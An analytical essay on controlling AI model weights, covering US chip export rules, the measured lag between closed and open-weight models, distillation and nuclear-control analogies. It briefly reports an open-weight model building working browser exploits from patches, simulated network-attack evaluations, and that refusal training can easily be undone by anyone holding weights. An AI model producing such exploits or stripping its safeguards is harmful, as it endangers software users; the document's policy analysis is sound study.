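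The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but their effect on Chinese models is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers had not changed much. It expected export controls and China's limited chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, although Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

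The United States has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres, which suggests that the rules are turning customers away. The article's estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind is less useful because it comes with no calculation. Chinese developers can turn to Huawei, but by the article's figures, Huawei's next chip will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

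These reports are evidence of delay and expense, but they don't show how good Chinese models would be without the controls. A Chinese company still makes the strongest open-weight model. Comparing developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that had their own chips, before and after the rules changed, would help estimate the controls' effect.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

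Once an open-weight model can do what a closed one does, guarding the closed model's weights no longer keeps that ability from anyone. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long independent rediscovery takes. In May 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to estimate that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

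The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as leading closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulations of this kind, and its simulated networks have no active defenders.

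CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry reported on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

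| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Roughly 2 to 6 months at launch for several leading models |

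The tests differ, so the rows don't show whether the lag grew or shrank during 2026. A model's measured lag is also smallest at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good models in private before releasing them, which would make the true lag longer. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

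These estimates are all under a year. Rediscovery takes longer than it did for the neutron counts of 1939, which took weeks, but much less time than any country's bomb programme. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi, so an American rule against publishing weights would not cover the strongest open-weight model.

### How distillation shortens the lag

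Distillation (training one model on another's answers) doesn't need much data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

How closely a distilled copy matches R1 depends on the copy's size and on the test. On MATH, a mathematics test, R1 scored 97.3 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9. On the competition problems in AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9 per cent, against 79.8 for R1.

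Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several-fold, but not eliminate it. Models also learn to reason through trial and error, and developers have to pay for that training themselves. According to the AI research newsletter Interconnects, distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and the credit belongs to the company's work on data, algorithms and scale. Both judgements rest partly on how well the finished models perform, which is indirect evidence of how they were trained.

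Developers also copy ideas. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months. As with Hiroshima, knowing that the approach worked gave rivals a reason to try it.

If distillation matters a lot, the developer of a hosted model can lengthen the lag by limiting bulk queries. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and the US government tightened its rules on renting chips in November. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

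### Demand and defence

Civilian demand for open weights is strong. Users can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model, and rely on a version that its developer can't withdraw. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. A broad ban would therefore turn many businesses and researchers into opponents, as the encryption rules did.

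Whether a defence can arrive in time depends on the danger. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, and software makers can use it to fix flaws. But open-source projects are already falling behind, and attackers can use their fixes to build attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used fixes to the Firefox browser to create working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

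Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

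Biological weapons may have no equivalent of a software patch to wait for. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defence would keep up, because such weapons seem easier to make than to defend against.

### Two differences without a good precedent

The physicists of 1939 understood the danger they feared, and the NSA knew what the software flaws it had found could do, but a developer may release weights without knowing everything the model can do. Other people can find new abilities by asking better questions, connecting the model to other software or training it further. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate the abilities of open-weight models because it did not tune the models to the tasks.

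McMillan and Abelson's 1940 letter is a partial precedent for model weights. They missed its connection with fission, but a referee who knew the field could have spotted it before publication. No referee can list every ability of a large model, though the developer of a hosted model can at least add safeguards when someone finds a dangerous ability.

The other difference is that a model has many kinds of use. When officials refuse a licence for weights, the buyer loses help with translation, programming and medical research. Centrifuges, machine tools and encryption each do one kind of job, although the last two have many users. Developers can try to remove only the dangerous abilities, as Tencent did with its cyber functions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is less reliable because, according to AISI, anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

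### Three readings of the history

Controls will fail for weights that anyone can already download, as some people conclude from PGP, DeCSS and the gun files. Those cases are weaker evidence about weights that have never left the developer. The short lag between closed and open-weight models is a better argument against controlling those. If an open-weight model will match a closed one in six months, guarding the closed one keeps its abilities from others for only about that long.

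Scher, Abecassis and colleagues largely accept that estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think that if the United States paused AI development alone, it might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. But they conclude that countries should control chips together, as countries have tried to do with nuclear material. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They think inspectors could enforce this because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and come from a concentrated supply chain.

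Counting chips is the part of the plan that nuclear history supports best. But training methods keep improving, so the same number of operations produces stronger models over time, and Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research. Those restrictions depend on containing ideas, and nuclear controls contained ideas much less well than they contained uranium.

The plan also needs rivals to agree. According to Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement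 on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

A third view is that such analogies mislead in both directions. Hatz finds several objections to the comparison among 43 works that draw on nuclear history and their critics: AI is a more general technology than nuclear weapons, software is harder to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the risks. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn about borrowing from computer security.

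Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because it can provide concepts, show which failed approaches to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of using comparisons to raise questions, but answering them still requires studying AI.

Model weights are easy to copy, like PGP, and hard to make, like enriched uranium. Much of the disagreement comes from choosing a precedent that shares only one of these features. Which precedent fits better depends largely on whether anyone outside the developer already has the weights.
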